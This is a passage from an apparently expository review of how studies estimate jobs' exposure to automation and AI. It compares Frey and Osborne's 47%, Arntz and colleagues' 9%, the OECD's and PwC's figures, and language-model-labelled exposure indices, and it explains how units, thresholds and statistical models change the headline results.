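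Individuals differed more than the groups did. The robotics experts' counts had a standard deviation of 10, so roughly a third of them would have marked fewer than 19 occupations or more than 39. The average of five such experts would typically differ from the group's mean by four or five occupations, and Frey and Osborne's group, whatever its size, was one sample from a varied population. Walsh didn't refit the classifier to his respondents' labels, so we don't know how they would have changed the 47% estimate. His published counts also don't show which occupations the groups disagreed about.

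### Software that nobody has built yet

The most influential labels of recent years concern large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of them at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, labelled tasks instead of whole occupations and asked about time instead of replacement. Their rubric has three main labels:

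- E0, no exposure: the model doesn't save much time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, cuts the time for the task by at least half at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with software: the model alone doesn't do this, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

"The same quality" means the recipient wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped with the work. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% requirement "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators could interpret it easily.

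People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied the rubric. Their labels lead to three measures, depending on how much an E2 task counts:

| How E2 tasks count | Tasks exposed, human labels | Tasks exposed, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15% | 14% |
| Half | 31% | 35% |
| Fully | 47% | 56% |

The share of tasks therefore rises more than threefold when software that doesn't yet exist counts in full. The number of workers affected rises much more. By the human labels, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% had half or more exposed once other software counted. In the 2024 *Science* version, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected rises from 1.8% to just over 46%.

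E2 is similar to the 2013 phrase "conditional on the availability of big data" because both have the labeller assume that the machine has something it lacks. But Eloundou and colleagues reported their results both with and without E2.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how the choice of labeller affects how many US workers are counted as being in occupations with exposure above 0.5. They compared GPT-4's labels from 2023 with new labels from seven language models whose weights anyone can download.

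| Credit for an E2 task | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4's labels (millions) | Workers above 0.5, seven newer models (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With GPT-4's labels, the estimate runs from 5.5 million to 74.1 million workers, about 4% to 57% of those counted, depending on how much credit goes to tasks that rely on further software or on image understanding. That range is wider than 9% to 47%, even though the labels stay the same. The newer models give a narrower range because they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in these categories, against 41% for GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve, since the answer depends on what the index is for. An agency planning training for next year might reasonably give them none, while one planning for the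 next decade might give them a lot.

They also tested the effect of what the labeller is told about the work, which was the subject of Coelli and Borland's complaint about the accountants. When the seven models were given little more than the task and the occupation, 69.0 million workers were above 0.5. The number fell to 39.0 million when the models were also given news and research passages, data on working conditions, and an instruction to break each task into steps and judge it by the step that took the most time.

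Some occupations scored very differently than they had in 2023. In a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues weighted to fit use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Part of the change reflects more capable AI rather than the labeller or the instructions, because the new rubric described the systems of 2026.

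Economists still use the 2023 scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes them as a measure of what was technically feasible for a language model in early 2023. It notes that Eloundou and colleagues stated these limits, but that later users do not always repeat them.

### Language models as labellers

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged their human labellers' weaknesses. They labelled many of the tasks themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models but came from a narrow range of occupations. For much of the work, the contractors saw only a general activity, not the occupation it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques across a counter and an online merchant emailing a confirmation.

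GPT-4 labelled every task together with its occupation, using a prompt that the team had adjusted to bring its answers closer to a sample of the team's own labels. People and GPT-4 still often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on direct exposure (E1) for 80.8% of tasks, but each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so two raters who marked that many at random would agree on about 75%. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had given it to. So although the two figures in the first row of the exposure table, 15% and 14%, are close, they refer largely to different tasks.

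Agreement was higher when E2 tasks counted fully (82.1%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and a correlation of 0.65). It was higher still for whole occupations, where some of the differences between tasks cancel out. Rewording the rubric also changed GPT-4's labels, with a correlation of 0.61 between its direct exposure labels under two versions. Eloundou and colleagues advised against treating either the human or the GPT-4 labels as the truth.

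Labelling with language models is cheap enough that researchers can now repeat the whole exercise with a different labeller, which nobody did in 2013. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine models from three companies the same rubric and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupational group. They then weighted the answers by how important British workers said each task was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

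The models agreed much more about the order of jobs. The rank correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.74 and 0.92, and every model put research and development managers near the top and construction labourers near the bottom. The ranking of jobs by exposure is therefore fairly stable, but the estimated number of highly exposed jobs depends on the model.

Henseke and colleagues also measured how much the ordering moved when they changed one thing at a time, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency:

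| What changed | Consistency of the ordering |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Nothing but chance (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Replacing one Google model with another from a different generation changed the order of the jobs as much as switching to another company's model did. Raising the required time saving per task from 25% to 50% hardly changed the order, but it cut the share above 0.5 from 29% to 4%.

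The choice of model can reverse a finding. Henseke and colleagues estimated how adverts for exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT's release, allowing for how easily people could do the work from home. The estimate was positive and significant using scores from seven models, but small and negative using scores from two others.

Averaging the nine models' ratings gives a much more consistent ordering than relying on one model, but it can't remove an error that all nine share. The models' training data probably includes many articles about which jobs AI will affect, so their ratings may partly reflect common opinion. Henseke and colleagues wrote that their method could not detect this. The scores predict which workers say they use AI, but public discussion could influence both the models' ratings and the workers' answers.

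### How far the indices agree

Older indices agreed poorly with one another. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared scores from studies that first appeared between 2003 and 2019, including Frey and Osborne's and Arntz and colleagues'. For the median pair, one set of scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the other. The closest pair, at 49%, came from a single study that applied the same method to AI patents and software patents. Some pairs were negatively correlated.

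Indices of exposure to language models agree more closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Eloundou and colleagues' scores and an index by Felten and colleagues, which links AI applications to the abilities that each occupation needs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) used entirely different prompts, but its scores still correlate highly with those of Eloundou and colleagues. It presents this as support for using language models to do the labelling.

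But these indices can disagree about particular jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through trial and error with rewards. It gives low scores to firefighters and occupational therapy aides, who come just above the median on Eloundou and colleagues' measure of direct exposure. Some of the agreement may come from one easy distinction, between physical work and desk work. Mouchel and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings from 2023 placed a non-physical task above a physical one about 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed, its ratings had only about a 54% chance of placing a task that people did with Claude above one that they didn't.

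The newer indices also give high scores to different workers. The theory-based index correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's scores, and *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that exposure to robots correlates negatively with exposure to language models across 332 occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores tend to be higher in badly paid occupations, while the more recent AI measures compared in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* tend to be higher in well-paid ones, with wage correlations of 0.27 to 0.54. These indices don't contradict each other if they measure different technologies. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 indices across 207 occupations and found that two dimensions account for 77% of the variation. The larger is general relevance to AI, and the other separates indices of work AI could assist from indices of work it could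 take over.

The differences are a practical problem for students choosing a career. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six earlier indices with a new one, found "marked heterogeneity in model predictions", and averaged five of the seven to get steadier advice. Averaging helps most when the indices make independent mistakes, but some of them share labels. One of the six, by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, uses records of what people do with Claude, but it gives 0 to any task rated E0 in Eloundou and colleagues' labels, however often people use Claude for it.

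## Occupations, jobs and tasks as the unit

Two research teams can agree on every label and still publish very different headline figures if they count different units. Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers and attributed the fall from 47% to 9% to this change. Other researchers have counted tasks or hours of work.

### A hundred bookkeepers

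Estimates for occupations, jobs and tasks measure different things. An estimate for bookkeeping as an occupation depends on whether machines could do the work in a single general description of it. An estimate for jobs depends on whether machines could do everything a particular bookkeeper does. An estimate for tasks measures how much of bookkeepers' work machines could do, which can be a large share even if no bookkeeper's whole job is automatable.

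Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues looked up these clerks in the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a survey of American workers that recorded exact occupations, which their PIAAC data did not. Only 24% of the clerks did neither group work nor face-to-face work with other people.

For 100 of these bookkeepers, a count by occupation puts all 100 jobs at high risk, because their score of 98% is above the 70% threshold. If machines can do everything except group work and face-to-face contact, they could do every task in 24 of the jobs. A count by hours also depends on how much time the other 76 bookkeepers spend with colleagues or clients, which the example doesn't include. Using an invented figure of a quarter, machines could do all the work of 24 people and three-quarters of the work of 76, which is the work of 24 + (0.75 × 76)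 = 81 people.

| Unit | Question | Result for 100 bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Could machines do bookkeeping? | 100 jobs |
| Job | Could machines do everything this bookkeeper does? | 24 jobs |
| Task, in hours | How much of the work could machines do? | 81% of hours (using an invented figure) |

If the 76 who work with other people spent only a tenth of their time doing so, 92% of hours could be automated, and if they spent half, 62%. The number of automatable jobs would be 24 either way, because one hard-to-automate task, however brief, is enough to exclude a job. The gap between occupation and job is wider for retail salespersons, an occupation that scored 92% for automation risk although only 4% of its workers worked without group work or face-to-face contact.

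PIAAC can't supply the missing hours, because it records how often workers do a task but not for how long. Arntz and colleagues turned the answers into numbers, such as 1 for a daily task, 1/7 for one done less than once a week and 1/30 for one done less than once a month. They then divided each number by the worker's total and treated the result as a share of working time. A bookkeeper who enters figures for six hours a day and phones a client for five minutes a day gets the same share for both. By this method, the task with the largest share for the average worker in their data is using fingers or hands, at less than 7% of working time.

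### The argument for scoring jobs

Arntz and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Firms automate particular tasks, and seldom a whole occupation.
2. Workers in the same occupation do different tasks.
3. Many workers in the occupations that Frey and Osborne called high-risk do some work that machines can't easily do.
4. A count of whole occupations therefore overstates the share of jobs at high risk.

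They took much of the evidence for the first two steps from other economists. Autor and Handel had shown in 2013 that tasks differ a great deal between workers in the same occupation. Spitz-Oener had found in 2006 that workplaces adjusted to earlier computers mostly by changing the mix of tasks within occupations, and less by shifting employment between them.

Arntz and colleagues used a regression to link Frey and Osborne's scores to American workers' answers in PIAAC, then scored individual jobs in 21 countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria, Germany and Spain. The US share was 9%, the same as the average. Other researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's occupation scores directly to national employment figures and put 35% of Finnish jobs and 59% of German jobs at risk, compared with Arntz and colleagues' 7% and 12%.

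Arntz and colleagues also estimated how much countries differed because of their mix of occupations. Austria's share of jobs at high risk of automation was 3.2 percentage points above the American one. Reweighting the Austrian sample to match the American mix of occupations hardly changed the gap (3.3 points), so it came from differences within occupations. Korea's share was 3.1 points below the American one, although its mix of occupations alone would have put it slightly above. They suggest that countries differ partly because firms organise work differently, since jobs in Italy and Germany involve less communication than jobs in the US and Britain.

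### When variation lowers the count

Differences between workers in the same occupation don't by themselves lower the share counted as high-risk. Suppose that high risk means a score above 70%, and that half of a country's workers belong to an occupation that scores 80% and half to one that scores 60%. A count by occupation puts 50% of workers at high risk. Now let individual workers' scores spread around each occupation's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17 points. About 72% of workers in the first occupation and 28% in the second now score above 70%, so the total is still 50%.

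Variation between jobs can make even less difference in an occupation that scores as high as bookkeeping. If 98% were the average of individual bookkeepers' scores, no more than about 7 in 100 could score below the 70% threshold, even if everyone else scored 100%. In Arntz and colleagues' example, 76 in 100 bookkeepers do work that machines can't easily do. If that work is enough to bring a job below the threshold, the 98% must have been too high. Their disagreement with Frey and Osborne is therefore partly about how high the scores should be, whichever unit is used.

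Frey and Osborne's rule that one hard task was enough to label an occupation 0, or not automatable, should have kept the scores down. An O*NET description covers everyone in an occupation, but a single worker may do only some of the listed tasks. If the description of bookkeepers mentioned meetings with clients, a labeller who followed the rule strictly would give them a 0, even though 24 in 100 bookkeepers never hold any. Occupation scores would then understate the share of automatable jobs. They overstate it if the labellers called occupations automatable despite their hard tasks, as Coelli and Borland thought they had done with accountants. Arntz and colleagues' criticism of using occupations as the unit therefore depends partly on a criticism of the labels.

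Their two examples also fit their own regression poorly. Group work is one of the two things that supposedly protect the bookkeepers, but in the regression, cooperating with colleagues hardly changes a worker's score, and spending more time selling raises it. More specific kinds of contact with people, such as training them, influencing them or giving presentations, clearly lower the score.

### Do all taxi drivers do the same job?

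In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey accepted that scoring individual workers had its merits, but thought that variation within occupations "probably plays a minor role". They argued that a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same work in every company and place, and that all truck drivers will be exposed to autonomous vehicles once they arrive. They found it hard to believe that differences between workers in the same occupation could explain the gap between the OECD's 14% and their own 47%. They also pointed out that the OECD had not published how the exposed workers were distributed across occupations, and that two or three occupations might account for the entire 14%.

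Six years later, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training, Automation, and Wages*, published something close to what Osborne and Frey had asked for. They scored more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries from their PIAAC answers, using weights that Nedelkoska and Quintini had estimated for tasks such as negotiating, influencing people and solving complex problems. They reported the average and the spread for 40 occupational groups. Food preparation assistants had the highest average, 61%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Production and services managers had the lowest average, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The two groups overlapped, with 5% of the food preparation assistants scoring no higher than the average manager.

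Falck and colleagues found substantial variation in every group, including drivers. The average standard deviation was 16.9 points in the countries with finer occupational codes and 16.7 for the broad groups, even though broad groups might be expected to vary more because they mix different occupations.

Some of this spread is probably noise. Workers reported their own tasks on a five-step scale from "never" to "every day", and two people with identical jobs can answer differently. In Germany, interviewers questioned the same people again about three and a half years later, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, although the questions had changed. People with high scores in 2012 tended to have lower ones in 2015. Falck and colleagues concluded that workers in the same occupation were becoming more alike, but errors in the 2012 answers would produce the same pattern, because people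 who score high by accident are unlikely to do so again. Pay is better evidence that the differences are real, because workers with lower scores earn more than others in the same country, industry and occupation. That wouldn't happen if the scores varied only by chance.

Osborne and Frey's point about drivers may hold even when drivers' tasks really do differ. A truck driver who solves complex problems more often than another will get a lower automation risk score, but an autonomous truck could replace both if those problems arise from driving. The difference protects the first driver only if it involves work that the truck can't do, such as dealing with a customer over a damaged load.

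The scores are also evidence against the idea that the choice of unit explains most of the gap between 9% and 47%. The highest group average is 61%, so if every worker had their group's average score, nobody would reach the 70% threshold. Some workers do reach it when scored individually, so with these scores, moving from occupations to jobs raises the high-risk share. Averages for narrower occupations might put a few of them over the threshold, but probably not many, because the finer codes left the spread within occupations almost unchanged.

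Osborne and Frey also objected that Arntz and colleagues used workers' sex, age, education and income to help predict their automation scores. By this method, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. In the regression, being a woman lowers the score by less than one point, but a degree lowers it by up to 12 points compared with only basic schooling. Education may be a reasonable proxy for tasks the survey didn't ask about, but not for a taxi driver with a PhD. Some of the variation Arntz and colleagues found between jobs therefore comes from differences between the people who hold them.

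### How firms and workers change jobs

Osborne and Frey also argued that differences between jobs might not last. Firms that want to use a new machine can simplify the work to suit it. In 1900, farm labourers' tasks varied somewhat with the soil and the weather, but nearly all farms in developed countries eventually adopted the tractor.

The count of 24 jobs among the 100 bookkeepers is right only if firms leave every job as it is. The other 76 bookkeepers spend a quarter of their time in meetings, which adds up to 19 full-time jobs. If firms could redistribute the work freely, 19 bookkeepers could do all the meetings and 81 jobs would go, the same as the share of hours that can be automated. If firms could also get rid of the meetings, for example by having clients upload their receipts, all 100 jobs would go. Choosing a unit therefore means assuming how far firms can reorganise work. Over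 a year or two, most firms have to keep jobs roughly as they are, so 24 is probably the better guide. Osborne and Frey's argument is stronger over several decades.

Reorganisation can also protect jobs. Arntz and colleagues stress that workers can move to tasks that complement the new machines, such as monitoring them. Falck and colleagues found that workers who had received job training in the previous year had automation scores 4.7 points lower than otherwise similar workers. The trained workers did more negotiating, teaching and planning of other people's work. Falck and colleagues can't fully rule out that employers choose to train people whose jobs are already safer, but the estimate hardly changed when they accounted for German workers' earlier scores.

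### Estimates between 9% and 47%

Nedelkoska and Quintini, whose 14% is the best-known estimate between 9% and 47%, also scored individual jobs. They fitted their model to the Canadian PIAAC data, whose large sample and detailed occupational codes let them match workers to the labelled occupations much more precisely than Arntz and colleagues could. They also chose survey questions that resembled Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks and left out the demographic variables. Osborne and Frey suggested that omitting these variables might be why the 14% estimate was higher than 9%.

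For the US alone, however, the improvements made little difference. *The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023) gives Nedelkoska and Quintini's US figure as 10%, one point above Arntz and colleagues'. The two teams disagree much more about some other countries. Arntz and colleagues put 11% of Slovak jobs and 10% of Norwegian jobs at high risk, while Nedelkoska and Quintini's figures are 34% and 6%. Much of the gap between 9% and 14% therefore comes from countries other than the US, and studies with similar averages can differ widely on a particular country.

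Nedelkoska and Quintini also found less evidence than Arntz and colleagues that automation risk differs between countries mainly because people in the same occupation do different tasks. In the results Quintini presented in 2019, the differences between Canada and other countries came equally from the mix of occupations and from what people did within them.

Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of variation between workers more directly. They asked 35 Austrian experts for new judgements about common occupations and matched the answers to PIAAC data. When they assigned everyone in an occupation the same typical set of tasks, 20% of Austrian jobs were at high risk. When they used each worker's own tasks and the same kind of statistical model, the share was 12%. Accounting for variation within occupations thus lowered the estimate by two-fifths. However, a different kind of model raised the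 estimate to 45%.

In *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market*, Dengler and Matthes (2018) made their own judgements instead of using Frey and Osborne's labels. They took about 8,000 tasks from a German database of occupations and judged whether computers or computer-controlled machines could already do each one by following programmable rules. If machines replaced whole occupations, 47% of German employees would be at risk. If machines replaced only certain tasks, 15% would be. Both figures used the same judgements about tasks, so the estimate fell because Dengler and Matthes dropped the assumption that an occupation is either replaceable or not. Differences between workers in the same occupation played no part, because the database doesn't describe individual workers. Dengler and Matthes had already written in the subtitle of *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt*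 (2015) that there is hardly any occupation in which machines can replace people completely.

This is better evidence for the effect of the unit than the comparison between 9% and 47%, because Arntz and colleagues changed the data and the statistical model as well as the unit. It also supports their premise that firms automate tasks more easily than occupations, but it does not confirm their 9% estimate. The 15% is close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues estimated for Germany, but Dengler and Matthes counted only work that follows programmable rules, a narrower test than Frey and Osborne's.

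In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey found that existing technology could fully automate very few occupations, but could automate about half of the activities that people are paid to do. Both results can be true because most jobs combine activities that can be automated with others that can't. MaRS (2019), a Canadian innovation centre, reports a similar pattern from a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, in which most occupations included some tasks suited to machine learning but few were fully automatable. A journalist could use McKinsey's figures to write either that automation threatens hardly any occupations or that it threatens half of all work.

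The same percentage can measure different things. *The talented Mr. Robot* applied both Frey and Osborne's method and McKinsey's to Canada's workforce. Frey and Osborne's method put nearly 42% of the labour force at high risk, while McKinsey's estimated that machines could do nearly 42% of paid tasks. If those tasks were spread evenly over all jobs, nearly 42% of each person's work could be automated, but no job would be fully automatable.

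*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a later OECD paper, used an even smaller unit. It surveyed AI experts about roughly 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET to identify which occupations needed them. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a machine can match a specific skill than whether it can do everything an accountant does. But because the method relies on O*NET, it again treats all accountants alike.

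## The statistical model and the 70 per cent threshold

Suppose two research teams score the same 100 jobs for automation risk. The first team gives 47 jobs a score of 0.90 and the other 53 a score of 0.145. The second team's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Both sets of scores average 0.50, so both teams expect machines to be able to do about 50 of the jobs. But if a job counts as high-risk at 0.70 or above, the first team has 47 high-risk jobs and the second has about 9.

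| Threshold | Jobs above it, clustered scores | Jobs above it, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the team with the bell curve would have published the more alarming headline.

The real studies differ in much the same way as this artificial example. In the American survey data that Arntz and colleagues used, Frey and Osborne's occupation scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, while Arntz and colleagues' own scores for individual workers cluster much nearer the middle. The OECD's later scores are also mostly in the middle. As Osborne and Frey pointed out, the median job in that study had a 48% probability of automation, although the OECD classed only 14% of jobs as high risk. A bell curve with a median of 48% and a standard deviation of 20 points would have 14% of jobs above 70%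 and another 32% between 50% and 70%, matching the shares the OECD published. With a threshold of 50%, the OECD's headline figure would have been 46%.

### Why yes-or-no labels push scores apart

Frey and Osborne's labels don't record how close each decision was, so a model fits an occupation labelled 1 (automatable) best by giving it a score of 1. In an ordinary logit, if some combination of the ratings separates the 1s from the 0s perfectly, larger weights always improve the fit and push the scores closer to 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne's Gaussian process is less extreme, because it gives an occupation unlike any labelled one a score near 50%. But the labellers had chosen only clear cases, and most other occupations resembled one group or the other, so most scores were still far from 50%.

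Coelli and Borland thought the resulting U-shape, which Frey and Osborne had read as successive waves of automation, was "much more likely to be a simple artefact" of using a logit-type model with almost evenly split labels. They also tested how much the threshold mattered, for Frey and Osborne's scores and for two logits they fitted to the same 70 labels. One logit used the nine O*NET ratings unchanged, and the other added their squares and some interactions.

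| Threshold | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logit | Logit with squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.70 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 43% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

The figures are shares of US employees. Coelli and Borland left out the self-employed, which is probably why they got 48% at the usual threshold instead of 47%. The three models' estimates differ by only 7 points at a threshold of 0.70 but by 30 points at 0.95. The estimate from the logit with squares and interactions hardly changes with the threshold, probably because a model with that many terms can fit 70 labels so closely that it gives most occupations probabilities close to 0 or 1.

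Coelli and Borland called the choice of threshold "necessarily arbitrary". Later teams mostly kept 70% so that readers could compare their results with Frey and Osborne's, which is the reason PwC's analysts gave. The comparison is fair only if a score of 70% means the same thing in each study.

In 2018 Osborne and Frey argued that their scores formed two clusters because the model was confident, and that this confidence was justified because the model mostly predicted hidden labels correctly. But they measured this by the AUC from their validation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score's distance from 0.5 would turn 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.10 into 0.30 without changing the order, so the AUC would stay at 0.894. Only occupations that originally scored at least 0.90 would then reach the threshold, and by Coelli and Borland's count the high-risk share would fall from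 48% to 31%.

Frey and Osborne also compared their models by log likelihood, a measure that penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, and their preferred model did best on that too. This is better evidence that the extreme scores were justified, but it covers only the occupations the labellers found easy.

### The regression behind the 9%

Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's finished scores, which ran from 0 to 1, instead of the 70 labels. The scores were hard to match to people because the American PIAAC data put workers into only 39 broad groups. For example, human resources managers (0.55%) and compensation and benefits managers (96%) belong to the same group, so the data don't show which score applies to a given manager.

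They dealt with this in six steps:

1. They made a copy of each American worker for every score that the worker's group allowed, and gave the copies equal weights that added up to 1.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the scores from the workers' characteristics.
3. They used the equation to predict one score for each worker.
4. They increased the weight of copies whose scores were close to the prediction and reduced the weight of the others.
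5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until the weights stopped changing.
6. They used the final equation to score workers in all 21 countries.

Steps 2 to 5 are an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are missing. The missing information here is each worker's exact occupation. The equation in step 2 is a fractional logit, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1:

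*ŷ*ᵢ = exp(β₁*x*ᵢ₁ + … + β_N*x*ᵢ_N) ÷ (1 + exp(β₁*x*ᵢ₁ + … + β_N*x*ᵢ_N))

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted score of worker *i*, the *x*s are the worker's characteristics and the βs are the weights on them. The new weight of copy *j* of that worker, whose score is *y*ᵢⱼ, is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of *f*(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢⱼ) over all copies of worker *i*)

where *f* is the standard normal density, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

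That bell curve is very wide compared with scores that can't differ by more than 1. If a manager has only the two possible scores above and the equation predicts 0.30, the copy with the score of 0.0055 gets a weight of 0.54 and the copy with 0.96 gets 0.46. If Arntz and colleagues applied the formula as they wrote it, to scores between 0 and 1, the loop did little to identify each person's occupation, and the equation had to fit something close to the average of all the scores in a group.

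Even with exact occupations, a regression would pull the scores towards the middle, because it predicts the average score of people with similar characteristics. In an ordinary linear regression, the variance of the predictions is the variance of the original scores multiplied by the share of variation that the predictors explain. The clustered scores in the opening example have a standard deviation of 0.38. Predictors that explained 16% of their variation would give predictions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same as the bell curve. A fractional logit behaves similarly, and if it includes a constant term, it reproduces the average of the scores it is fitted to. So Arntz and colleagues' method could cut the high-risk share drastically while leaving the average risk roughly unchanged.

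A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the worker does a mixture of tasks that are easy and hard to automate, as Arntz and colleagues' argument implies, or that the survey answers do not show whether the worker's occupation scores 0.05 or 0.95.

### Sex, education and income as predictors

Most of the characteristics in the equation describe tasks, but Arntz and colleagues also included sex, education, income, measured skills, industry and size of firm. Besides their complaint about the taxi driver with a PhD, Osborne and Frey objected that including education and income turned one of their own results into an input, because they had found in 2013 that people in occupations with high scores tended to have less education and lower pay.

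The objection is a good one against individual scores, but the demographic variables are a poor explanation for the low headline figure. Extra predictors normally spread the predictions out, which would raise the share of jobs scoring above 70%. PwC's analysts also used education and reached 38%. Nedelkoska and Quintini left the demographic variables out and still got only 10% for the US.

### How PwC got from 9% to 38%

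PwC's analysts were surprised that two studies with such similar starting points had reached such different results. They rebuilt Arntz and colleagues' dataset, using a US Census Bureau table to match American occupational codes to international ones. They ran the same loop with a fractional logit and reproduced the published curves for both occupations and individual jobs.

They then reran the procedure with three increasingly large sets of predictors. As the set grew and the model fitted better, the curve moved away from the centre and became more like the distribution of occupation scores, and the high-risk share rose. They concluded that Arntz and colleagues' low share was an artefact of the predictive model.

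For their own estimate, they used the loop only to weight the copies of each worker. They then trained a separate classifier on the weighted data and recalibrated it on the original American sample. This gave high-risk shares of 38% for the US, 35% for Germany and 30% for the UK, compared with Arntz and colleagues' 9%, 12% and 10%. In PwC's UK results, the high-risk share varied most by education. It was 46% among people with no qualifications above GCSEs (school exams usually taken at 16) and 12% among graduates.

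The experiment shows that the 9% depends on which predictors the team chose. It doesn't show that 38% is nearer the truth, because the model's target was still Frey and Osborne's occupation scores. A model that predicted them perfectly would give every bookkeeper 98% and reproduce the occupation-based result. A model can miss a worker's score because it can't identify the worker's occupation, which is a defect, or because the worker's job really is unusual, which is what Arntz and colleagues wanted to measure. A better fit reduces both kinds of miss. PwC's analysts also didn't list the predictors in each set or report how well each model fit, so readers can't tell how much of the shift came from identifying occupations better.

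PwC's analysts agreed with Arntz and colleagues that accounting for the tasks individual workers do lowered the estimate somewhat compared with Frey and Osborne's. But they wrote that Arntz and colleagues had greatly exaggerated the effect.

### The same experts, different models

Lorenz and colleagues were able to change the model while keeping the same experts and survey. In December 2017 and January 2018 they questioned 21 academics and machine-learning specialists and 14 people from Austrian companies, some of whom they found through data science meetups in Vienna. They asked whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over the characteristic tasks of each of roughly 100 of Austria's most common occupations "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". A yes meant that the work would change a lot, not necessarily that machines could do all of it. This is a weaker condition than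 Frey and Osborne's, so the similarity between the Austrian 45% and the American 47% is partly a coincidence.

The fractional model used the share of experts who said yes, which was 0.93 for accounting and bookkeeping clerks, 0.75 for general office clerks, 0.50 for pharmacists, 0.36 for software developers and 0.18 for waiters. For the binary model, Lorenz and colleagues kept only the occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, and rounded the share to 0 or 1. That left 45 occupations, 16 labelled 1 and 29 labelled 0. Pharmacists and software developers dropped out, and office clerks got the same label as bookkeepers.

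They fitted the models to German workers, whose PIAAC records have detailed occupational codes, and then scored 2,051 Austrians. Both models used the same personal characteristics and the same 40 tasks. In further runs, they varied the level of agreement an occupation needed for the binary model.

| Model | Unit | Occupations used | Austrian jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Job | At least 90% of experts agreed | 57% |
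| Logit | Job | At least 75% agreed | 45% |
| Logit | Job | At least 50% agreed | 24% |
| Fractional | Occupation | All | 20% |
| Fractional | Job | All | 12% |

Another binary method, linear discriminant analysis, gave 54%, 48% and 25% at the three levels of agreement, so the type of binary model made little difference.

The logit and the fractional logit use the same formula. If Lorenz and colleagues had entered every expert's yes or no as a separate observation, a logit would have given essentially the same equation as the fractional model. Their binary estimates are higher because of how they processed the labels. Leaving out the occupations on which experts disagreed accounts for 21 of the 33 points between 45% and 12%, and rounding the remaining disagreement to 0 or 1 accounts for most of the other 12.

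Frey and Osborne made a similar selection when they labelled only the 70 occupations they were most confident about. If they had also labelled the doubtful ones, their headline figure would probably have been well below 47%.

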